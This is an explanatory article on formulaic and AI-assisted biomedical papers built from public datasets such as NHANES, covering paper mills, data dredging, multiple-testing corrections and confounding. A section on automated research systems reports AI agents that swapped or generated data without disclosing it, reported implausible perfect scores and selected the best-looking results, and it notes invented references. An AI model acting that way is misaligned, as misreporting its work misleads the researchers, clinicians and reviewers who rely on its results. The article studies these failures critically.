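# AI-generated and formulaic papers in biomedical journals: the February 2026 reports and the evidence behind them

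## The February 2026 reports and how medical papers are published

Biomedical journals publish the studies that doctors, health agencies and the writers of clinical guidelines rely on. Since about 2023, these journals have published a fast-growing number of formulaic papers that closely resemble one another. Each uses a large public collection of health data to report a statistical link between a possible cause and a disease, in much the same words as the others. The data are real, so the papers are not fabricated in the usual sense, but many of the links they report are unreliable. Researchers who study the problem suspect that part of the growth comes from the use of large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text and code.

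### What the reports described

At the start of 2026, much of the press coverage of AI and bad research was about computer science, especially the large conferences where AI researchers publish. A typical example from 1 February is *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026), a news article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished on its site. "Slop" is critics' word for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. The article's figures come mostly from companies that make software for detecting AI-written text. One of them, Pangram, examined the papers and reviews submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely, and more than half of the content in 9% of the papers. One paper that reviewers suspected of being AI-generated still ranked in the top 17%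 by reviewers' scores.

Another conference, NeurIPS, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. The detection firm GPTZero checked papers that NeurIPS had accepted and found more than 100 faulty references in 50 of them. According to Fortune (2026), the firm's software looked up each reference and flagged those that matched no real paper or only part of one, and an employee then checked every flagged item by hand. Some references pointed to a real paper but credited it to several people who do not exist.

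The conferences did not ban AI. In November 2025, ICLR restated its policy that authors and reviewers may use an LLM if they disclose it, and that they are responsible for whatever it produces. Some researchers cited in MEXC's article attributed the growth in papers to more people entering the field rather than to AI. The same disagreement comes up with medical papers.

In January, The Atlantic's *Science is Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) had extended the complaint from conferences to scientific journals in general. Mandy Hill, who runs academic publishing at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, told the magazine that people were using ChatGPT and similar tools to make fraudulent or shoddy work look plausible. This has made it slower and technically harder for editors and reviewers to tell good manuscripts from bad ones.

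On 23 February 2026, Spick, Onoja and colleagues reported in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* that for nine of the 36 health datasets they examined, the number of papers had risen sharply in ways that suggest mass production. KFF, an American health policy organisation, also published a bulletin that month, *How AI Can Both Detect and Enable Fraudulent Research*, which drew attention to a study of suspected fakes among cancer papers.

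Reports of this problem in medical publishing began at least nine months before February 2026. University of Surrey's *AI tools may be weakening the quality of published research, study warns* (2025), a press release from May 2025, announced a study of "science fiction" papers built on a single American health survey. Two months later, Nature's *Low-quality papers based on public health data are flooding the scientific literature* (2025) covered an analysis of five databases. The researchers behind that analysis suggested that people might be using LLMs to mass-produce articles, or that companies might be churning out papers to order, but did not claim to have settled which explanation was right. By February, the number of databases had grown to nine.

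### From manuscript to published paper

The way journals review medical studies helps explain why they are vulnerable to this. After writing up a study, researchers send the manuscript to one journal. An editor, often a working scientist who does the job part-time, reads it and can reject it immediately, which is called a desk rejection. If the manuscript seems to have a chance, the editor sends it for peer review, asking a few researchers in the same field (usually two or three) to read it and comment. The reviewers are normally unpaid, and they normally judge only the manuscript, without rerunning the analysis or checking the raw data. They recommend acceptance, rejection or changes, the authors revise, and the editor decides.

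Authors can submit a rejected manuscript to another journal, and then another, and each new set of reviewers usually doesn't know what the previous reviewers thought. A persistent author has a fairly good chance of eventually getting a mediocre paper published.

Peer review arose partly to cope with too many manuscripts. The historian Alex Csiszar told The Atlantic that editors were already complaining of unmanageable numbers of submissions in the early 19th century, and sending articles to outside experts reduced their workload. The practice became widespread only during the Cold War, when science funding surged and journals multiplied.

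The publishing system works as long as papers take much longer to write than to review, which may no longer be true. *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, 2026) described a demonstration in which agentic AI (software that carries out a chain of tasks without human intervention) produced a plausible new paper in 30 minutes. A human expert would need several hours to review that paper carefully.

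Traditional journals charge libraries for subscriptions. Open-access journals let anyone read for free and charge authors instead, typically several hundred to several thousand dollars per accepted paper. A publisher that relies on these fees earns more by publishing more, and earns nothing from a rejection. The Financial Times' *A tide of fabricated research risks scientific integrity* lists rising fees among the causes of the problem, along with profit margins that often reach 30 to 40% at the largest journal groups.

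But publishers also have an incentive to keep bad papers out, because they lose money and reputation when those papers come to light. KFF noted that large publishers have retracted (formally withdrawn) thousands of papers linked to fraud, and that some had to close whole journal subsidiaries.

Most people looking for medical research use PubMed, a free search service that the US National Library of Medicine runs. When a paper is indexed in PubMed, the service holds a record of it that doctors, guideline panels and anyone else can find by searching. The library mainly vets journals, and it adds papers from approved journals as they are published. Indexing therefore does not mean that anyone at the library has checked a paper's findings, and weak papers appear in the search results alongside strong ones and look much the same.

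Authors put up with the fees and rejections because their careers depend on publications. Universities and hospitals count papers when they hire and promote, and funders consider them when they award grants. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) treats this "publish-or-perish" culture as one of the conditions that let low-quality publishing thrive long before AI arrived. The pressure can be especially hard on clinicians, who may need papers for promotion but have little time or training for research. In letters to five US agencies in February 2025, House Republicans argued that pressures on Chinese researchers had increased the demand for fabricated work, according to KFF's summary. The letters are political, but the mechanism is plausible, because some people who need a paper for their job and struggle to write one honestly will buy one.

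### Paper mills

The BMJ's *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026) defines paper mills as companies that produce manuscripts designed to look like genuine research, often with fabricated, manipulated or duplicated data and images, and sell authorship of them. The buyer is listed as an author, and the journal receives what looks like an ordinary submission from a research group.

The charity Full Fact's definition is a little wider. In its *Paper Mills*, the product can be a "low-value" article as well as a fraudulent one, and the mill guarantees to place it in a journal. The narrower definition mostly covers businesses that sell fakes, while Full Fact's also includes a business that runs a quick analysis of real public data and sells the author slots, even if every number in the paper is correct.

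Adam Day, whose British company Clear Skies helps publishers catch scammers, goes after paper mills, the companies that sell papers in bulk. He told The Atlantic that he has little interest in the lone scientist who has ChatGPT write a paper or two.

Paper mills do not publish their sales, so nobody knows how much they produce. The cancer study in KFF's bulletin gives an indirect measure. It used a machine-learning model, trained on known paper-mill publications, to screen millions of cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged nearly 10% of them. The flagged share of each year's papers rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the 2020s, and in recent years it passed 10% even in high-impact journals. A flag means that the text resembles that of retracted papers, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof of fraud. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, after most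 of the period studied, so paper mills did not need AI to get started, though it may help them now.

### Four kinds of paper that coverage often merges

"AI-generated research" can refer to at least four things. They differ in what is wrong with them, and in one case possibly nothing is.

Medical researchers now normally do a real study, write it up, and have an LLM fix the English or tighten the prose. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated how many papers had involved an LLM by comparing how often words that LLMs favour appeared before and after the tools became widespread. The estimate for open-access biomedical papers at the end of 2025 was 89%. A Chinese news report on the study, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), adds that the signs were more common in papers from countries where English is not the main language,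 as one would expect if many authors use the tools for translation and grammar.

Andrew Gray of University College London pointed out in the same news report that current detection tools cannot distinguish text that AI wrote from scratch from text that AI only edited. Even AI editing is some cause for concern, because 58% of results sections showed signs of AI in December 2025, and a made-up number there could do real damage. But if nearly nine in ten papers show such signs, the signs are of very little use for identifying bad papers.

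A **formulaic paper** reports a real analysis produced from a template. The dataset and the people in it are real, and the authors (or their software) did run the calculation. But they chose the question because the data made it easy to ask, and the next paper is the same except for a different vitamin or disease. An author could do this by hand, but an LLM makes it faster because it can write both the code and the text.

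LLMs generate likely text, so they can produce plausible references to papers that don't exist, and an author who doesn't check them will submit them anyway. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit by Topaz and colleagues. One in 277 is about 0.4%, but individual papers can be much worse. In an article on bowel surgery, a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. Fabricated references are good evidence that nobody read the manuscript carefully, but they do not show that the data are false. A paper can also cite only real work and still report a worthless finding.

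In a paper with **fabricated data**, the authors or a paper mill invent measurements or present an image from one experiment as if it came from another. This is plain fraud and the traditional business of paper mills. The Financial Times figure of more than 100,000 fake biomedical papers a year refers to papers of this kind, not to formulaic ones. The newspaper says the surge began 15 or 20 years ago and that AI has since made faking much easier.

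A single paper can fall under several of these headings at once. A formulaic paper will often have AI-polished text, and it may have a made-up reference or two. This is probably why the categories blur so easily in the retelling. Take GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), a post from the group behind a widely used system for rating medical evidence. Its headline announces that "AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases". The study behind the headline is the one by Spick and colleagues, who were more careful. They wrote of "hallmarks" of paper-mill activity, and of growth that is due "in part" to AI-assisted and formulaic work. (The databases are not filling up with anything, either. They are the raw material, and the papers pile up in the journals.)

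The Surrey-led work, and the reporting that grew out of it, is mainly about formulaic papers. The cancer study is the exception, since it looked for papers produced by paper mills, where fabrication is common. An editor who suspects fabrication can ask for the raw data or look for duplicated images. Neither check is likely to reveal a problem in a formulaic paper, because the data are public and genuine, and someone who downloads them and repeats the analysis will often get the same result.

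## How a formulaic paper is made from a public health dataset

The "science fiction" papers in the University of Surrey's press release all used one dataset, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The American government runs the survey to track the nation's health and diet. Participants answer interview questions, have a physical examination and give samples for laboratory tests. The survey works in two-year cycles and aims to recruit about 10,000 people for each. The 2021–2023 release has more than 700 variables, and over the years the survey's variables have covered subjects as varied as blood cadmium, sleep and dental health.

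Each NHANES cycle recruits new people, so the data are cross-sectional, meaning they record each person at one point in time. A researcher can see that people with low vitamin D were more often depressed when surveyed, but not whether the low vitamin D or the depression came first.

Anyone can download the NHANES files without asking permission. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) contrasts this with the UK Biobank, a large British health dataset. Researchers who want Biobank data must describe their project to a review committee, sign a legal agreement, pay a fee and quote their application number in anything they publish. The Biobank also posts the approved research questions on its website, which makes it harder to change a question later without anyone noticing.

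### From two variables to a manuscript

The best source on how these papers are constructed is the study announced in the Surrey press release, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025). Suchak, Aliu and colleagues collected 341 NHANES papers that each linked one predictor to one health condition, such as vitamin D to depression. They call this design single-factor. They worked from the finished papers, so they could see which choices the authors had made but not how much of the work an LLM had done.

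Epidemiologists have traditionally chosen which pair of variables to study based on something such as their patients, a laboratory finding or two earlier studies that disagreed. They would then read for days or weeks to find out whether anyone had already answered the question. Now a person can paste a list of NHANES variables into an LLM and ask for pairs that look unpublished, and an agent with access to a literature database can check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes researchers handing literature searches, database queries and analyses to agents that finish in minutes instead of hours or days. This is useful to a researcher with a good question. Without one, the gap in the literature becomes the reason for the study, and some gaps exist because nobody thought the link was plausible.

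The next step is to assemble the data. NHANES keeps each topic in a separate file for each cycle, so a study of vitamin D and depression over several cycles means downloading laboratory, questionnaire and demographic files and matching them by participant. This is tedious by hand, but Suchak and colleagues list five general-purpose software libraries, free add-ons for the programming languages R and Python, that can fetch the data automatically. The latest version of one of them, RNHANES, dates from 2019, so this step was already fairly easy three years before ChatGPT. With an LLM, the user no longer has to know R or Python.

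The user can also skip the documentation, which is riskier. Laboratories change their methods between survey cycles. NHANES also recruits extra people from some groups, so an analyst has to weight the results to make them represent the country. An LLM may well get this right, but a user who hasn't read the documentation can't tell whether it did.

The analysis itself hardly varies. Suchak and colleagues found that the large majority of the papers used the same method, which ends in an odds ratio. The usual way to get one is logistic regression, which fits an equation like this to the data:

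log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (low vitamin D) + c × (age) + d × (sex) + …

Here p is the probability that a participant is depressed, and "low vitamin D" is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. The computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that fit the data best. The odds ratio is e raised to the power b. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of depression are twice as high among people with low vitamin D as among people with normal vitamin D who are the same age and sex and match on the other variables in the model. If the result is also statistically significant, it can be written up as a paper.

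In a careful study, most of the thinking goes into choosing which variables to adjust for. For example, people who are ill may stay indoors, get less sun and so have less vitamin D. The illness could then explain both the low vitamin D and the depression. Choosing the variables takes knowledge of the disease, and a researcher without it would normally have asked a colleague or a statistician. The formulaic papers typically adjust for a standard set, such as age, sex, smoking and education. An LLM can write the script for this in seconds, and an agent can also run it, read the error messages and fix the errors.

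Some systems do more than run a given model. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes SPARK, a system from Cologne for pathology (the study of diseased tissue), in which the language model generated hypotheses about which tissue features mattered and turned them into working code. There is nothing scientifically wrong with this, but it means a person can leave both the hypothesis and the analysis to the software.

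The analyst also chooses which years and which people to include. NHANES has used its current depression questionnaire since 2005, so there are seven cycles from 2005 to 2018, and 28 ways to pick an unbroken run of them. With five choices of group (everyone, men, women, under 60, over 60), a single pair of variables gives 140 possible analyses. Running them all by hand would be tedious, but a short loop of code can do it. Suchak and colleagues warn that anyone with ready access to computing can search for whatever combination gives a significant result. This practice, called data dredging, makes false findings much more likely.

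Suchak and colleagues found choices of years that are hard to explain. Two papers tested the same index of inflammation against diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although both measures were available from 1999 to 2020. Across the whole collection, the median paper used only four years of data. Some restrictions are reasonable. The most common window was 2007–2018, and stopping at 2018 makes sense because the pandemic interrupted the next cycle and its data need separate handling. Many variables are also missing from some cycles. But authors can give such reasons in a sentence, and Suchak and colleagues criticise the papers for leaving them out.

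Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, see this as the main danger of giving data analysis to agents. In their view, agents speed up an old problem, in which someone produces plausible analyses and keeps revising them until one is publishable. The judgment lost here is mostly about when to make choices. A researcher who chooses the question, years and groups before looking at the data will find out if the hypothesis is wrong. If those choices are made after seeing the results, the paper can still present them as the original hypothesis, and readers have no way to know.

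The last step is writing the text. The introduction explains that depression is common, the methods section describes NHANES in much the same words as every other paper, the results section repeats the tables, and the discussion suggests a biological mechanism. This could take a clinician writing in a second language weeks. An LLM can draft it in minutes from a table of results, and the tools are free or nearly free. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (27 January 2026) announced a free workspace for writing scientific papers with GPT-5.2 built in, open to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account.

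Writing a paper also requires an author to make sense of the result and read the studies it is supposed to fit with. When nobody does this, the references can be wrong. *Research with AI Agents* reports that models that can search the literature invent fewer references than models that can't. However, roughly a quarter to a half of the citations from current search-equipped models were to real, relevant papers that did not support the claim. Someone would have to open the cited paper to notice.

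An author can also use an LLM to reword an existing paper instead of starting with data. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) addressed the concern that generative AI is making such repeats easier to produce in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*.

### One template, many titles

Suchak and colleagues searched for papers whose titles contained "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". A typical title is therefore something like "Association between [predictor] and [condition]: a cross-sectional study of NHANES [years]". Changing the predictor, condition or years is enough to produce a new paper.

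The 341 papers covered 169 predictors and 138 conditions. Pairing every predictor with every condition would give 23,322 titles. Most of these pairings would be absurd or show no link, but a paper factory needs only a small share of them to work. For depression alone, the predictors included blood cadmium, overactive bladder, muscle mass, dietary vitamin C and about two dozen others. One research group linked the same predictor, an index of body shape, to calcium deposits in the main abdominal artery in one manuscript and to cognitive impairment in another. The group submitted the two manuscripts to different journals at the same time, and both were accepted.

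Swapping the predictor and the outcome gives another title, and takes almost no work when the result is an odds ratio. In a made-up example, 50 of 400 people with low vitamin D are depressed, as are 50 of 750 people with normal vitamin D. The odds of depression are 50 to 350 in the low group and 50 to 700 in the normal group, so the odds ratio is 2. If depression is the predictor instead, the odds of low vitamin D are 50 to 50 among depressed people and 350 to 700 among the rest, so the odds ratio is again 2. The two odds ratios are always equal in a two-by-two table, and they usually stay close after adjusting for age and sex.

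In a study that followed people over time, the two questions would be different, because one condition would have to come before the other. In a snapshot like NHANES, an author can write up either direction. Suchak and colleagues give the example of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. One paper tested whether it was associated with gum disease, while another tested whether a score for healthy behaviour predicted a raised level of it. The two papers used different pairs of variables, so this isn't a literal reversal. The researchers describe a full reversal as the extreme case, a way to produce more manuscripts without a physiological reason for them.

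### What happens when software does every step

Each of these steps is easy to hand over separately. Several researchers have tried handing over all of them.

In the 30-minute demonstration by Barnett and Spick, no human came up with the hypothesis or interpreted the results. The two researchers don't name the tool or the dataset, or report submitting the paper to a journal. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a manuscript can be produced that quickly, but weak evidence of its quality. It also can't show how the papers already in print were made. The Surrey collection ends in October 2024, when systems that could carry out a whole study were only just appearing, so most of its authors probably had a template and, at most, a chatbot.

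Spick has also tried Prism on published data about ripening vegetables. The task is much the same as with a health survey, since the software starts from data that somebody else collected and has to produce a manuscript.

*Closing the Empirical Loop* describes three cognitive science studies that a group of AI agents carried out with human participants. People launched and monitored the experiments, and later chose between versions of the figures. The agents analysed the data and drafted the manuscripts on their own, including one that was 31 pages long. A formulaic NHANES paper takes less work because the survey data have already been collected.

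Scientific American reported that the AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research, produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140, as estimated by Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind it. A graduate student might need a semester to write a first paper of that kind. The system's work also had invented references, duplicated figures and weak methods. Barnett and Spick note that manuscripts and author slots can sell for thousands of dollars, so a paper mill may tolerate these flaws.

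In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University examined the steps two such systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of the AI Scientist, take to produce a paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. The data were rows of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule sorted into "accept" and "reject". Each system had to build a program that learned the rule and then write a paper about it.

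In one experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. If 30% of the answers are wrong at random, even a program that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 70%. The researchers ran each system 20 times. The AI Scientist reported a score of 100% in three of its runs and 97% in another.

Both systems sometimes changed the data they were given, though neither looked at the test answers. In five of its runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the dataset or generated a new one, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did each of these things once and disclosed neither. According to its logs, it generated the synthetic data to make training or prototyping faster.

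Shah presented the work at a research integrity conference in May 2026. According to an extract of Science's news story carried by Library Learning Space (2026), both systems made up data and "p-hacked", meaning they ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. "Made up data" fairly describes what ended up in some of the papers, but it suggests an intention to deceive that isn't evident in the logs.

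The p-hacking charge is based on a separate experiment. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both try several versions of a study and use an automatic score to choose between them. They should choose using the training and validation data, and look at the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions and reversed the test results, so that the version with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result, and vice versa. A sound scoring method would have kept choosing the same version. The AI Scientist never chose the version with the weakest training and validation results before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

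Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, both on machine learning, and they warn against assuming that the results apply to other fields. If they do apply, selective reporting is a bigger worry for NHANES papers than invented data. Anyone can download the survey and rerun a regression, which would expose a made-up dataset. But if an agent tried 140 versions and reported only the best one, the result would still reproduce.

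The team had another AI model look for flaws in a set of projects, half of which had a flaw, including some that the team had planted. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Both systems are now old, and newer agents fail in different ways. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents completed all of the research engineering, and the researchers saw no significant attempts to game the evaluation. But the agents were bad at presentation. Both of their papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to a desk rejection, and one had no figures in its main text. A template prevents these problems because it settles a formulaic paper's layout before the work begins.

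Made-up numbers also seem to be less common than the Carnegie Mellon results might suggest. *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026) checked the numbers in papers by nine research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers were real values that the agents had taken from their own files and attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that only looked for each number somewhere in those files passed almost all of them. The equivalent in an NHANES paper would be an abstract that reports the odds ratio for women over 60 as the result for all adults. A reviewer with only the manuscript would have no reason to doubt that figure.

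## Why single-factor studies produce false findings

A paper can report every number correctly and still reach a false conclusion. Some links between a predictor and a disease are flukes that disappear when researchers test them in new people. Others are real, but the predictor doesn't cause the disease as the paper implies. It may only accompany the real cause, or the disease may have come first. The usual statistical remedy, a stricter significance threshold, helps only with the flukes.

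### The 341 papers

Suchak and colleagues built their collection of NHANES papers by searching the research indexes PubMed and Scopus for titles that followed the typical pattern. The search covered January 2014 to 9 October 2024. Two researchers screened the results, and a third settled disagreements. A paper qualified only if it proposed a statistically significant link, so the collection excludes studies that looked for a link and found none.

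The papers appeared in 147 journals, and ten of those journals published 43% of them. An average of about four papers a year came out from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the part of 2024 that the search covered. Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’* (2025) gave the 2014 to 2021 figure as four papers in total, which overstates the increase.

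The authors' locations also changed. The primary author was based in China for 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020, and for 292 of the 316 papers after that. Suchak and colleagues suggest that publication incentives in China may explain this, but also that a few small groups could be producing very large numbers of papers. An author's address is not evidence for or against any particular link.

### What a 5% threshold lets through

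A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if no real link existed. By convention, a link counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. So when there is no link, about one test in 20 still comes out significant.

A 5% false-positive rate is tolerable for a researcher testing one question, but NHANES allows researchers to test many. With 700 variables, there are 700 × 699 / 2 = 244,650 possible pairs. If none of them were really linked, about 12,200 would still be statistically significant at the 5% threshold, or roughly 36 for every paper in the Suchak collection. Each could become a paper with real data, correct arithmetic and a significant but false result.

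Many of the variables are in fact related. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* (Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai, 2026) paired 619 exposures, such as nutrients, pollutants and smoking, with 305 bodily traits, such as cholesterol and lung function, and could test 123,774 of the pairs. Researchers who test many hypotheses can apply a multiple-testing correction, which makes the standard of significance stricter. The study used one of the strictest, the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This gave a threshold of about 0.0000004, and 5,674 pairs, or about 5% of those tested, passed it.

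They then looked at the survey's two-year cycles separately. Of the links that had passed this correction, 41% reached ordinary significance in more than one cycle, compared with 0.8% of those that had failed both this correction and a milder one. This isn't an independent check, because the pooled data already included those cycles. A single cycle also has too few people to detect many weak links. Still, the gap is large, and a link with a p-value of 0.03, which is good enough for a single-factor paper, would have been in the 0.8% group.

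Unlike the atlas by Patel and colleagues, single-factor papers don't let readers see how many tests were run. If 28 teams each test one predictor of the same disease and publish separately, no team has an obvious reason to correct for the other 27 tests. Suchak and colleagues point out that one team that tested all 28 predictors and corrected for the number of tests could reach completely different conclusions from the same data.

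Medical researchers were failing to correct for multiple tests long before LLMs. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) describes a cancer trial that compared 18 outcomes and reported all six with p-values below 0.05 as significant. A mild correction would have left four of them significant, and the stricter Bonferroni correction would have left two. Even a paper about one predictor can contain many tests. The commentary *Depression score and body mass index mediate the association* criticised an NHANES paper on vitamin C and female infertility that analysed subgroups and several other nutrients without correction.

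### The 28 depression papers

Depression was the most popular condition in the Suchak collection, with 28 papers, all but four of them from 2023 or 2024. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as if one team had produced them, and applied a correction that Benjamini and Yekutieli devised. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those that pass. The formula is:

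adjusted p = p × m × c(m) / rank

Here m is the number of tests, and the rank is a p-value's position when they are all ordered from smallest to largest. The term c(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.93 when m is 28. With 28 tests, the correction therefore multiplies each p-value by about 110 (28 × 3.93) and divides by its rank. If a result further down the list has a smaller adjusted value, the smaller value applies to both. A link remains significant if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

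Inflammatory bowel disease ranks 13th, with a p-value of 0.002. Its adjusted value is 0.002 × 110 / 13 = 0.017, so it remains significant. Blood pressure ranks last, at 28th, with a p-value of 0.044. Its adjusted value is 0.044 × 110 / 28 = 0.173, so it is no longer significant. Both values match the ones Suchak and colleagues published. Of the 28 links, 13 remain significant after adjustment.

The older Benjamini–Hochberg correction uses the same formula without c(m), and gives a very different answer:

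| Predictor of depression | Rank | Reported p | Benjamini–Yekutieli | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 13 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Muscle mass | 15 | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.015 |
| Vitamin D | 23 | 0.032 | 0.153 | 0.039 |
| Blood pressure | 28 | 0.044 | 0.173 | 0.044 |

The milder correction leaves the largest p-value, for blood pressure, at 0.044 × 28 / 28 = 0.044. That is below 0.05, so blood pressure and the 27 links ranked above it all remain significant.

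Passing the Benjamini–Hochberg correction does not vindicate the papers, because any list of p-values that are all below 0.05 will pass at the 5% level, even a list of 28 flukes. The correction depends on including non-significant results, and the search included only significant ones. Researchers often leave non-significant results unpublished, so nobody knows how many there were. Testing 560 variables unrelated to depression would produce about 28 significant results by chance, and NHANES has more than 700 variables.

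The stricter correction also depends on the unknown number of tests. If researchers had tried 700 predictors and only these 28 had been significant, the adjusted p-value for bowel disease would be about 0.77 instead of 0.017. Even the milder correction would give 0.11. Suchak and colleagues used 28 because they could not determine the true number and because many NHANES variables have no plausible connection to depression. They expect any such choice to be contentious.

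On the other hand, their correction may be too strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or depend on each other in a particular positive way. The extra factor c(m) extends that guarantee to every kind of dependence, but Benjamini and Yekutieli called the worst case "quite bizarre" and rarely encountered in practice. The figure of 13 could therefore be too low because the correction is severe, or too high because it leaves out unpublished tests. It illustrates the problem but is not a count of true and false papers.

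If all 28 links were flukes, their p-values should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.05, with perhaps one below 0.001. Twelve are below 0.001, so chance alone can't explain the whole set. But 13 of the other 16 are between 0.020 and 0.044, not far under the 0.05 limit, and real links of decent strength tend to produce more very small p-values than borderline ones. Sixteen results are too few to prove anything, but there is more reason to doubt the borderline ones than the rest.

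A link that fails the correction can still be real. Physical activity, which is on the list twice, passes in a 2022 paper (p < 0.001) but fails in a 2024 paper (p = 0.032).

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

These corrections assume that each reported p-value is valid. If an author tried several versions of the analysis and reported only the one with the lowest p-value, that value was too low before any correction. When there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts reaches significance at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Analyses of different years and groups from the same survey use overlapping data, so the risk rises more slowly, but it still ends up well above 5%.

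Suchak and colleagues looked for signs of this data dredging in 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score based on counts of platelets and two types of white blood cell. They compared the years that each paper used with the years available when it came out. By their count, four papers used all the data and ten used only part. (Their published table has an exact match for only three, so the number of partial analyses may be 11.)

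Some of these cases are fairly innocent. The papers on overactive bladder and kidney stones left out only the data after 2018, which the pandemic disrupted. But according to the same table, nine papers left out earlier years. The obesity paper used 2011–2018, although NHANES has measured weight and waist size since 1999. A paper on liver injury used only 2017–2020, although three of its four liver tests also go back to 1999. Suchak and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from the finished papers which authors chose their years or hypotheses after seeing the results.

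Authors can also choose which variables to adjust for, and this choice may matter even more. In *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery*, Tierney, Anderson and colleagues (2021) examined 39 links between factors such as diet, exercise and smoking and indicators of heart risk. They ran 10,000 versions of each analysis, with a different set of adjusting variables each time. For 30 of the 39 links, at least one version gave a significant positive result and at least one a significant negative result.

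That standard is easy to meet in 10,000 attempts, and many of those versions are ones no epidemiologist would defend. Some links were also very stable. For example, heavier people had higher blood pressure in practically every version. But a small change sometimes reversed a result. The link between calcium intake and thigh bone density was significant in one direction after adjusting for phosphorus, and in the opposite direction after adjusting for vitamin B12.

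Fa and Culjak showed the same thing with AI agents, using vitamin D and depression in the 2017–2018 NHANES data. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and another to find no link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found no link, with a p-value of 0.855.

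The two results conflict less than they appear to from the p-values. In the same units, the second agent's margin of error runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. But an author could still write them up as two papers with opposite conclusions. The "significant" result is also a difference of only 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, which no patient would notice.

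How readily AI agents select results seems to depend on the setting. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to do so in one setting but did so in up to 100% of their analyses in another. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, and many of their reports passed a methods review.

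*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers told two agents to pick whichever defensible result best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both increases were within the margin of error. The instruction did affect one agent's final verdicts, which matters because many readers look only at the verdict.

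### Links that are real but misleading

Blood cadmium is one of the 13 predictors of depression that survived correction. Tobacco smoke contains cadmium, and smokers are more likely than non-smokers to be depressed. Smoking could therefore be a confounder, producing a link between cadmium and depression even if cadmium has no effect on mood.

In a made-up example, 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers take part in a survey. Among the smokers, 800 have high cadmium, and 20% are depressed whether their cadmium is high or low. Among the non-smokers, 200 have high cadmium, and 10% are depressed, again regardless of cadmium. But when an analyst combines the groups, 180 of the 1,000 people with high cadmium are depressed, compared with 120 of the 1,000 with low cadmium. The odds ratio is 1.6 and the p-value is about 0.0002.

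That p-value would survive the correction that Suchak and colleagues used. A bigger survey would make it even smaller, because the link really is in the data. Adjusting for smoking removes the link completely in this example, and formulaic papers typically do adjust for smoking. But in real surveys, a question about whether someone smokes doesn't capture how much they smoke or for how long, so part of smoking's effect can remain after the adjustment. The published cadmium result could still be correct, but a small p-value isn't enough to show whether it is.

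Patel and colleagues found that adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex and income reversed the direction of 932 of their significant links. For example, people with more cadmium in their blood tended to have a higher body mass index before adjustment but a lower one after it.

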